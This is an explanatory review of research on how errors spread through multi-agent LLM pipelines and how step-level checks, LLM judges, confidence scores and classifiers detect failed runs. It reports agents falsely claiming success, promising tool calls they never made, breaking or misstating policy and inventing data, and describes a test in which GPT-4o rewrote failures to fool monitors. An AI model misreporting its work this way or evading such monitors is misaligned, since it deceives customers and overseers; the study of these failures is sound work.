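One reason to chain agents is that a later one may catch an earlier one's mistake. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this at a single handoff in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. The receiving agent had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database's structure, and answered each question with and without a message from the agent before it. Of 2,667 questions that the receiver could answer correctly alone, it got 297 (11.1%) wrong when it saw the message. This rate reached 32% in the worst combination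 of model and benchmark.

The receivers mostly copied, giving the exact wrong answer in the message in 77 of 82 such cases that Gong and colleagues examined. Neither relabelling the message as unverified tool output nor telling the receiver to prioritise its own evidence made a detectable difference. Correct messages help, though, so withholding messages altogether is not a solution. When correct messages were withheld, accuracy on those questions fell by 21 to 25 percentage points.

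Even when an agent rejects an answer, it may replace it with a wrong one. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied agents that debated a question over several rounds or reviewed their own work. The debating agents changed an answer at 1% to 21% of opportunities, depending on the model and the benchmark. Across both methods, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases.

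These changes did little harm to accuracy, because fewer than 2% of them replaced a correct answer. Most exchanged one wrong answer for another. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics problems, 84% of their changes produced a wrong answer, but accuracy still rose from 37% to 45%. However, the 80% repair rate in the opening calculation looks optimistic for hard questions, at least for models that, like most in this study, do not reason at length.

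Models also sometimes correct an error without recording the correction in the log. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rarely reject an error explicitly when it appears in their own reasoning, but often do so when the same words are labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. They frequently work out the right answer without mentioning the error. A monitor may therefore find a false claim that no later step retracts, followed by a correct result.

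### Planner, executor, critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, counted how often each role in a pipeline repaired or damaged an answer. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviews both and gives the final answer. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in these roles on PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (exam questions).

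The planner's error rate ranged from 0.79%, for Gemini on PythonIO, to 40.49%, for GPT-4o on AGIEval. Claude was the best executor at repairing errors, correcting the planner in 10.01% of cases and spoiling a correct answer in 0.25%. GPT-4o was the most useful critic, repairing 5.20% and spoiling 0.89%. As a critic, Claude repaired 3.04% but spoiled 1.90%, which offset much of its benefit.

These rates appear to be shares of all AGIEval questions, including those that the planner got right. For example, 10.01% is 79 of the 789 AGIEval questions across the three pipelines with Claude as executor. If each planner's error rate was the same in every pipeline, the planners were wrong on about 161 of those questions, and Claude repaired roughly half of these errors.

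The final results depend heavily on who comes after the planner. This table compares two pipelines that both start with GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Planner wrong (GPT-4o) | Final answer wrong, GPT-4o in every role | Final answer wrong, Claude executor and Gemini critic | Gemini wrong when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| PythonIO | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
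| LogiQA | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% | 15.6% |

On two of the three benchmarks, two further calls to GPT-4o brought no net improvement. Claude and Gemini repaired much more, but the final result was never better than Gemini's own result. The simplest explanation is that the stronger models solved the questions again, and on LogiQA and AGIEval the earlier answers may have hindered them. Barrak concludes that the planner matters most, which is true if the later agents are no stronger than the planner. All three agents could see the original question, which the later steps in many workflows can't.

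### From a wrong figure to an approved report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a pipeline of four agents in which each agent sees only the text from the agent before it. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency.

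Their main example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion. Suppose the researcher reports $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% from the year before. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no filings to consult, finds the reasoning sound and approves the report.

The damage in this example goes beyond the 13% error in the original figure. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, Boeing's costs fell by about 4%. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, but the report now describes a rise that never happened and gives a cause for it.

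Singh and Pawar ran 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real company filings, and automatically altered 346 figures after the first stage. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then checked every stage's output for these errors. One was GPT-4o acting as a judge, without access to the true figures. The other was a simple program that compared numbers with reference data, including the researcher's output before the alteration.

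| Output of | GPT-4o judge | Number-matching program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final report, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Most of the drop in detection came at the first two handoffs, when the analyst turned figures into calculations and the writer turned calculations into prose. The reviewer changed little, so detection stayed nearly the same at the last stage. Once both detectors missed an error, they usually missed it at later stages too. 37 errors were detected only in the researcher's output, and another 31 only in the researcher's and the analyst's.

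However, the writer may have left an undetected error out of the report, leaving nothing to find. In a later experiment with a different model, about 39% of the altered figures were missing from the final reports even though nobody had checked them. The 23.7% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the errors that survived undetected. But a missing figure may already have influenced the report's conclusions, as the false cost figure did, and searching for the original number would not reveal this.

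### A chain that reduced errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors faded along a chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into single factual claims and gave every claim a score, with higher scores for claims that had less support. The hallucination score hᵢ of the i-th agent's answer is the average over its claims, and three measures describe how it changes along a chain of L agents:

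- the relative change at one handoff, ρᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) / hᵢ₋₁
- the total change, Γ = h_L − h₁
- the amplification factor, A = h_L / h₁, which is below 1 if the chain reduces hallucination overall

In two-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, an amplification factor of 0.837. In three-agent chains it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.645.

The order of the models explains part of this drop. GPT-5.3 seems to have gone first in all of these chains and LLaMA-3-70B third, since their average scores match those of the first and third agents to six decimal places. The scores could therefore fall simply because LLaMA scores lower than GPT-5.3. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders, and GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last, compared with 0.418 when it went first. The same model thus scored about a fifth lower when it had earlier answers to revise, which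 is a smaller drop than the headline factor.

From one agent to the next, 35.2% of tracked claims were corrected and 19.4% became less wrong, while 21.3% stayed hallucinated and 7.3% got worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% had been true before a later agent distorted or removed them. The hallucination score improved in the three-agent chains partly because agents dropped claims, and these omissions and distortions may be why factual accuracy still fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

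### What later steps can still see

Of the many differences between the two studies, the most important is probably whether later agents could find the correct information. Each agent in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains received the original question and all earlier answers, and a language model could answer the questions from general knowledge. Singh and Pawar's analyst had no way to learn Boeing's true costs.

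Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, varied this factor on its own. Their pipeline solved 120 arithmetic word problems in four stages, and they planted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first. When each stage saw only the output of the stage before it, three of the four models kept just 23% to 37% of the accuracy they had without the fault. When all later stages also saw the original problem, the same models kept about 70%. (The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, solved so few problems in the strict pipeline that the fault had no detectable effect.)

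When Bu and colleagues replaced the words of the problem with blanks, keeping the prompt about the same length, most of the gain vanished, so the improvement came mostly from the problem's content and not from the longer prompt. Passing on the full history of earlier outputs is a poor substitute for the problem, since that history contains the fault. On their main model, Qwen3-14B, showing the problem to the stage right after the fault was enough. This added about 60 tokens (word fragments) per problem, and showing it to further stages brought no more improvement.

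The models were small and worked without extended reasoning, and a word problem is unusually easy to restate in full. The result still fits the other evidence well. Barrak's executor and critic could repair errors because they could see the question. But access isn't enough, since Gong and colleagues' receivers had good evidence of their own and sometimes copied the wrong answer anyway.

Rereading the source also fails if the source is wrong. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of workflow, including sequential chains, debates and votes. When only one agent received the error, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points. When every agent that read the shared input received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Extra agents offer little protection in that case because they all start from the same false information.

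In the refund workflow, an invented order number is likely to fade if a later step rereads the customer's email and compares the numbers. If the later steps see only the order that the database returned, the error grows, because the wrong order determines the amount, the policy decision, the payment and the confirmation. The error also becomes harder to see, because the confirmation may state only an amount and a date, with no order number to compare with the email. If the software that loads the email attached the wrong customer's message at the start, the refund will go to the wrong person even if every step rereads that message accurately.

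## Why do checks on single steps miss these errors?

Developers can best catch an invented order number at the step that produces it, because the next step may replace it with a real customer's order. They therefore often test each output as it appears, without looking at the rest of the run. Five kinds of step-level check are common, and they would handle the invented number differently.

| Check | What it works from | Would it catch an invented order number? |
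|---|---|---|
| Format validation | The output and the required format | Not if the number has the right number of digits |
| Repeated sampling | Several outputs from the same prompt | Only if the model invents a different number each time |
| Model confidence | The probabilities the model gave its own words, or a confidence figure that it states | Only if the model was unsure |
| Comparison with a source | The output and a trusted document or record | Yes, if the check has the customer's email |
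| LLM judge on one output | The output and the judge's general knowledge | Only if the number looks odd |

*Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a method for improving tool calls, includes a typical format check. It accepts a call only if the function exists, all required arguments are present, the argument names match the tool's definition, and each value has the right data type. A correctly formatted request to refund order 4471 passes because 4471 is a whole number, even if no such order exists.

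Some systems go further and prevent the model from writing anything outside the required format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of this on BFCL, a benchmark that compares each tool call with the expected function and arguments. The Llama and Mistral models in the test already wrote valid calls every time, and the constraint didn't change their accuracy.

Repeated sampling relies on the idea that a model that is making something up will make up something different each time. The check runs the same prompt several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the *semantic entropy* of the groups. In its simplest version this is

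H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If five samples give one order number three times and two other numbers once each, H is 0.95. If all five give the same number, H is 0 and the check passes it.

### The evidence is in another step

Badave and colleagues order their five types of hallucination by how much context a detector needs. A detector can catch only the factual type from a single step, and it needs the true data to do so. Human reviewers assigned 247 type labels to the runs in Trajel, and 65 of these were factual. By this ordering, a detector would need at least the history of the run to catch the types in the other 182 labels (74%).

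The most common type of error was procedural, with 95 labels. Many procedural errors are skipped steps, which leave no output to check. If the refund workflow never compares the purchase with the policy, every step that did run may still pass its check. A referential error, such as citing a policy check that never ran, leaves an output, but only the log shows that the output is false.

A developer who tests only tool calls or only replies will also miss many errors. Nearly half of the procedural errors that the reviewers located, such as skipped or invented steps, were in actions, while the largest share of factual errors (40%) was in the agents' responses.

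Trajel's LLM judge shows how much a check depends on the evidence supplied. Its instructions list the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and the final response. The expected answers also outline the steps an agent should take, according to *AssetOpsBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the simulated setting. But the instructions include no record of what the tools returned.

Its results fit this pattern fairly well. In 141 runs, both the judge and the human reviewers found a hallucination. The judge named 78 of the 91 procedural errors in these runs and 50 of the 62 factual ones, but only 4 of the 19 logical errors and 3 of the 13 referential ones. A count of flagged runs would hide this weakness because it would include all 141 as successes. However, the logical and referential counts are small, and the judge's different definition of "referential" probably explains some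 of the misses. Only one person labelled each run, so it is unclear how often two people would agree on these types.

### A wrong value can look right

An error may not look wrong even in the step where it occurs. In their second experiment, Singh and Pawar gave four models the researcher's output from their financial pipeline, the stage where errors had been easiest to catch. The output contained the same 346 altered figures, and they asked the models to find suspicious claims without access to the company filings.

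| Model | All altered figures (346) | Dollar amounts (270) | Other large numbers (27) | Percentages (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 55.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 81.5% | 98.0% |

Errors in percentages were the easiest to catch, probably because a shift of 3 to 12 points is often large compared with the original value. A profit margin that jumps from 4% to 14% looks strange, but a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they actually were.

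Singh and Pawar conclude that judgement without the source has a ceiling that better models can't remove. This is right in principle, because nothing in the text separates a true value from an equally plausible false one. But the experiment doesn't show where the ceiling is. The strongest model did much better than the weakest, and it may have done so partly by recalling figures from public company filings in its training data. Singh and Pawar also give no false alarm rate for these judges, and a judge that flagged every figure would catch 100% of the errors. The altered dollar amounts were all off by at least 15%, and smaller errors, such as the 13% one in their Boeing example, are presumably harder to notice.

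Checks based on a model's own uncertainty can also miss a false value. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to trivia and science questions from four models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They drew 15 more samples for each wrong answer and separated the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. On the repeated errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing. The AUROC for token probability, the probability the model assigned to its own words, dropped from 0.65–0.86 on the varying errors to 0.46–0.63 on the repeated ones.

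Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that stayed the same, so repeated sampling may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Asking a different model is more promising. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer.

Sampling probably works even less well in the middle of a workflow. Once a false order number is in the prompt, every new sample starts from it. The copying that Gong and colleagues observed at handoffs suggests that most samples will repeat the false number and therefore agree with each other.

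Confidence scores predict failed runs well in some settings and poorly in others. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested them on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-27B, stated confidence predicted failure about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.485 on airline tasks and 0.523 on retail tasks. Token probability scored 0.205 and 0.301, meaning that the model tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. In the paper's main results, token probability reached 0.547 for the same model and benchmark, and 0.854 for Gemma4-26B on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks. Because the results vary this much, confidence scores need to be tested on a particular model and workflow before they are used to flag failures there.

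Even if the confidence score for each step is *calibrated*, the scores don't determine the chance that the whole run will succeed. Calibrated means that, for example, 90% of the steps with a score of 90% turn out to be right. Suppose each run has ten steps, and each step is right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, 35% of runs are error-free. If all the errors fall in the same runs, 90% of runs are error-free, and if every run has exactly one error, no runs are error-free. A score of 90% for every step is calibrated in all three cases.

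Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make this argument formally and find that errors in real runs are linked. In their tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Confidence seems more informative once a run is over. *Last Step Matters* (2026) cites a result from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, in which confidence at the final step had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.783 for the average over all steps.

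### False alarms add up

False alarms add up over a run, just as unrepaired errors do. If a check wrongly flags 5% of good steps, and the checks are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of good 20-step runs. To reduce that to 5% of runs, it could flag no more than 0.26% of good steps, about one in 390. Raising the threshold for flagging a step that far would also let more real errors through.

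In practice, a check's false alarms at different steps are rarely independent. The check might disturb only 5% of good runs if the same few unusual runs trigger it at every step, but it disturbs all of them if its false alarms are spread evenly, with one in each run. The operator has to measure the false alarm rate on whole runs, because the same rate per step is compatible with almost any rate per run.

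*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with verifiers, which are models that score a run after every step. Its verifiers for tool-using agents read the whole run so far rather than single steps, but repeated testing causes the same problem. Each score estimates the chance that the run will succeed, and the simplest rule raises an alarm if the score ever drops below a set limit. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this rule flagged 60% of good runs, when the target was at most 40%. It also flagged 84% of bad runs.

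A run triggers this alarm whenever its worst score crosses the limit. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take a sample of successful runs, record the worst score in each and choose a limit that few enough of those scores cross. This reduced false alarms to 12%, but the verifier then caught only 36% of bad runs. To recover some of the lost recall, they replaced the latest score with a ratio that uses all the scores up to step t:

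Mₜ = p(scores so far | the run fails) / p(scores so far | the run succeeds)

A high ratio means the sequence of scores looks more like those of failed runs. Several mildly worrying scores in a row can now raise an alarm, even if none of them would do so alone. The ratio is estimated from past runs, and the limit is set as before. With this ratio, the detector caught 78% of bad runs and flagged 31% of good ones, which is within the target.

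### Does more context solve the problem?

If the evidence of an error lies outside the step being checked, a detector that reads more of the run should do better. Badave and colleagues tested this by training three fairly small language models on Trajel's 225 runs.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | The thought, action and observation of one step | 0.613 |
| Natural language inference model | One step's thought and action, compared with all earlier steps | 0.689 |
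| Longformer | The whole run at once | 0.599 |

The inference model, which assesses whether one text follows from another, did best, so comparing a step with its history seems to help. But more context alone was not enough, since the model given the most text did worst.

The training set was probably too small for Longformer. It learns from one label per run, so it had at most 225 long examples, while BERT could learn from every step. The runs cover only 42 questions. The reviewers found logical errors in 21 runs and referential errors in 17, which is too few for a model to learn much about the types of error for which history should matter most.

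Longformer's published recall of 61.5% and precision of 47.1% are also hard to reconcile with the share of bad runs in Trajel as a whole, which is 68%. In 100 runs with that share, Longformer would correctly flag 42 bad runs and wrongly flag 47 good ones, but there would be only 32 good runs. The test runs must have had a different mix of good and bad, or the figures must be averages of some other kind. Badave and colleagues do not describe how they divided the runs between training and testing, so the ranking of the three detectors is tentative.

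Ma and colleagues found that using earlier steps helped more consistently. Their method, RUPA, links each step to the earlier steps that it continues, repeats or responds to, then passes uncertainty along these links. Across three benchmarks, the average AUROC rose from 0.566 with token probability to 0.656 with RUPA for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.712 to 0.780 for Gemma4-26B. These gains are useful, but a detector at this level would still miss many failures or stop many good runs.

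### The "clarity and justification" flag

Badave and colleagues report that one of the pass-or-fail flags that AssetOpsBench gives each run, "clarity and justification", predicted hallucinations much better than any of their trained detectors, with an AUROC of 0.908. Among runs that failed it, 94.3% contained a hallucination, compared with 9.1% of those that passed. These rates imply that 149 of the 158 failing runs and 5 of the 55 passing runs contained a hallucination, out of 213 runs with complete flags. Used as an alarm, the flag would catch 97% of runs with a hallucination and wrongly flag 15% of runs without one. Badave and colleagues take this as support for lightweight monitors that use such flags while the agent is working.

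The evidence does not yet support using these flags to monitor a live run. The paper's abstract describes them as available during the run, but according to its methods section, AssetOpsBench produces them at the end. The first version of *AssetOpsBench* instructs an LLM judge to compare the agent's thinking and final response with the expected answer. To pass the clarity test, the response must be clear, support its claims with evidence and not contradict the expected behaviour. A live monitor does not have the finished run or the expected answer that this judge uses.

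The flag may also measure nearly the same thing as the label it predicts. An agent that reports an anomaly without evidence has both given an unjustified answer and hallucinated. The judge's form includes a separate "hallucination check" next to the clarity question. The human reviewers didn't see the judge's hallucination verdict, so the agreement isn't automatic. But the high AUROC may mostly show that a person and a language model agree about which finished runs made unsupported claims.

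*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) gives a small contrary example from a competition that used the same kind of flags. In one illustrative entry, run on 11 tasks, the judge found hallucinations in two tasks and passed both for clarity. The only task that failed the clarity test contained no hallucination. Eleven tasks can't outweigh 213 runs, but they show that a fabricated answer can be clear and well argued, and such answers are especially likely to fool a human reader.

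A fair test of a live signal would ask a model after each step whether the observations so far support the latest claim, without showing it the expected answer. Badave and colleagues found that runs contained a hallucination 97.1% of the time when they failed both the clarity test and the check that their results had the expected form and content. They suggest testing this combination on new runs before using it to stop an agent.

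### Where step checks work well

Step-level checks are still worth having. A format check needs no extra model call, takes very little compute and can stop a malformed request before it reaches a tool. Its alarm also points to a particular step, whereas somebody has to search for the cause of an alarm about a whole run.

In the Chiller 6 run, a rule requiring the anomaly detector to return a non-empty result would have caught the problem at the third step, before the summarising agent wrote its false answer. Such a rule has to suit the tool, because an empty result from a database search may mean only that nothing matched.

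Step checks work best when the true source is available. At the researcher's stage, Singh and Pawar's number-matching program beat all the judges that worked without the source, but it could compare values with the researcher's original figures, which a real system would lack. In a later experiment, they used a similar program at the handoffs, and it rejected a correct value in only 1 of its 266 interventions.

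In the refund workflow, a line or two of code can check whether the order number extracted in the first step appears in the customer's email. That check would not catch the error if the customer mentions two orders and the model picks the wrong one, or if a later step issues the refund without checking the policy.

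## Can a language model that reads the whole run tell whether it succeeded?

A check that covers the whole run could detect that the refund workflow skipped the policy comparison. The simplest way to build one is to give the full transcript to a second language model and ask whether the agent completed the task. This LLM judge receives the customer's request, every message, every tool call and every result, so it has the history that step-level checks lack. It also needs no labelled examples or workflow-specific rules.

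The judge reads a transcript, but whether the run succeeded depends on the state it left behind. The transcript contains what the tools returned at the time and what the agent wrote, so much of the evidence comes from the agent being judged. If the payment tool returns "request accepted" and the bank rejects the payment an hour later, the transcript looks exactly like that of a successful refund. More often, the transcript does contain evidence of the failure, but it is scattered. For example, the agent may end with "your refund has been processed", and the judge has to notice that no payment call came before that message, or that the call was for the wrong order.

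### How often do agents falsely claim success?

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success on two benchmarks that check outcomes without reading the agent's words. The larger data set has 9,876 runs of τ²-bench's simulated customer-service tasks by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program compared the final state of each run with the expected one, and 1,730 runs failed.

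Advani then classified each failed run by searching its closing message for two sets of phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message contained wording such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set", and as an honest failure if it contained wording such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. Runs whose messages matched both sets or neither counted as ambiguous.

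| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | about 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In airline and retail, roughly one customer in ten got a confident report of a result that the database did not support.

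The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that it tended to use that reasoning to justify why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Human reviewers read 200 of the failed runs and agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of them. But the search does not compare the agent's message with its tool calls, so it cannot distinguish an invented cancellation from a real one that the policy forbade. In both cases, the database is wrong and the agent presents the task as done. The reviewers saw whole runs and confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels, which limits the problem if they checked each claim against the calls.

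In the second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents handle email, shopping and payments in simulated apps. They end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database field, so claims of success don't have to be identified from phrases. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that stopped without a status. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agents reported success 1,425 times (75.8%). They reported success 2,014 times across all runs, so about 71% of these reports were false. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much older than those in the τ²-bench data, and current agents may well do better.

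### Five judges

Advani gave 295 of the τ²-bench runs to five judge models and asked whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was in its answer. One prompt had the judge work through a checklist, and another had it review the run turn by turn. The most informative prompt added the benchmark's own specification, including the expected actions and success criteria, which the agent never had. These are the AUROCs for telling false successes from true ones.

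| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent text | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Full specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

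No score in the table exceeds 0.65, and many are close to what guessing would achieve. All five judges are more than a year old, so the table does not show how well the best current models would do.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs in which the agent admitted failure 0.27 to 0.36 points more likely to have failed than runs in which it claimed success, whatever the real outcome. The judges recognised failures that the agent admitted but missed those it reported as successes. The AUROC for rating these false successes as more likely to have failed than the admitted failures was only 0.18 to 0.30, whereas a perfect judge would mark both as failures and score about 0.5.

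The table suggests that confident language is only part of the cause. Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, mostly by a little, and removing all of the agent's text still left every judge at 0.605 or below. The judges must also have had trouble working out the final state from the tool calls, even with a list of the expected actions. Missing evidence may have made this harder. Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters when preparing runs for the automatic classifiers described below, and if the judges read the same shortened text, they did not see all of the evidence.

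The AppWorld test of judges is much less informative because all 200 runs had failed. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half, so the right answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was always no. Advani treats the best AUROC, 0.54, as a second demonstration that judges fail, but a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.5.

### Counting words instead

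As an alternative to judges, Advani trained three text classifiers on labelled runs. Two count single words and pairs of adjacent words, giving more weight to those that appear in few runs. One of these takes a weighted sum of the counts (logistic regression), and the other combines many small decision trees. The third, DeBERTa, is a small neural language model. On τ²-bench, all three had to tell false successes from true ones.

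| Runs used for testing | Logistic regression | Decision trees | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| From an agent model absent from training | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| From tasks absent from training | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| From a domain absent from training (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

An AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks is far better than any judge achieved. The classifiers do more than repeat the phrase search that defined the labels, even though they read the same closing messages it searched. When Advani retrained the decision trees without their 30 most influential words and phrases, the AUROC on random runs fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. A classifier trained on everything except the closing message still reached 0.924.

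The classifiers probably learn which kinds of run tend to end in false success. Domain is a strong clue. Telecom supplied 44% of the successful runs but only 15 of the 616 false successes, so a classifier that recognised only telecom would have an AUROC of about 0.71. Domain can't explain the whole result, because the decision trees scored 0.834 on the judges' test set, which Advani balanced across domains. But relying on it is consistent with the poor transfer between airline and retail, where the telecom clue is missing. Adding 100 false successes and 100 honest failures from the new domain to the training data raised logistic regression's score to 0.83 but made the decision trees worse.

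On AppWorld, decision trees that used only the sequence of app calls reached 0.95 on unseen tasks. Agents that repeatedly read data without trying to change anything tended to claim success falsely, while agents that repeatedly tried to place an order tended to admit failure. Because this data set also contains only failed runs, the trees predict only whether the agent wrote "success" or "fail", which an operator can read directly from the status field.

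### Is it really 72% against 13%?

In Advani's paper, if human reviewers can look at only the 10% of τ²-bench runs with the highest scores, the decision trees find 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%.

These two figures come from different mixtures of runs. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's data and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. False alarm rates give a fairer comparison. The classifier caught 72% of false successes while flagging about 5% of good runs, and the judge caught 13% while flagging about 8%, so the classifier is still far ahead.

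The 72% is probably too high for new tasks. Together with the results at other review rates (51% found when reviewers see 5% of runs, 89% when they see 20%), it implies an AUROC of roughly 0.9. The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.825 on tasks absent from its training data, so the 72% most likely comes from tasks that were in that data.

The classifier takes about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, while a call to a judge takes about four seconds. It can therefore quickly pick out runs for people to check, but half of its alarms were false at the 10% rate, and a larger share would be false where false successes are rarer. Advani recommends using it only to choose runs for human review, and suggests comparing the run directly with the environment when the stakes are high.

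In a small experiment, GPT-4o turned 50 honest failures into false successes by rewriting their closing messages to claim success. The decision-tree classifier gave only 10 of the 50 a false-success probability above 0.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs they assessed. If they changed those verdicts to "completed", they still recognised about three-quarters of the rewritten runs as failures, while the classifier caught a fifth, so the two methods may not be as similarly vulnerable as Advani says. The earlier messages and tool calls, which remained in the rewritten runs, probably helped the judges.

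### Why telecom was different

In airline and retail, only the agent can change the database. In telecom, which includes tasks like troubleshooting a device, the simulated customer can also act and see whether the problem has gone away. Advani suggests that this discourages false claims, since a customer whose phone still doesn't work can say so before the conversation ends.

That is plausible, and it would matter for workflow design, because a developer could add a second party with its own view of the state. But τ²-bench has only one such domain, telecom, which differs from the other two in many other ways. The phrase search may also undercount telecom cases, because many of its phrases concern refunds, bookings and cancellations, and none match a claim like "Your connection is working again." Undercounting can't explain the whole gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were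 a false success, the share would rise from 3% to 21%, still less than half the share in airline or retail. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

A run can also end in the correct state and still contain hallucinations. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call such runs *corrupt successes* in *Beyond Task Completion*. They re-examined runs that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, had scored as successes.

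Their method adds six pass-or-fail tests to the benchmark's own score. Four concern the agent's integrity:

- whether its actions followed the policy
- whether its statements about the policy were true
- whether it did what it claimed to have done
- whether the data it reported matched what the tools had returned

The other two ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. If U is 1 for a run that the benchmark scores as a success and 0 otherwise, and each test I is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the stricter score is the product

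U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

so a single failed test reduces it to zero.

| Agent | Domain | Benchmark success rate | Rate after all six tests | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
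| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own measure but lower on the stricter one. The models also fail for different reasons. Mistral often miscalculated refunds or made up flight details. Kimi mostly misstated or broke the policy. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to take an action after the customer had agreed to it, but never made the tool call.

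The score counts all violations equally, so a minor misstatement of the rules disqualifies a run just as a forbidden payment does. Some operators would find that too strict. But a monitor that compares only the final database with the expected one would pass all of these runs, including one where the customer got the right refund but was misinformed about the airline's rules.

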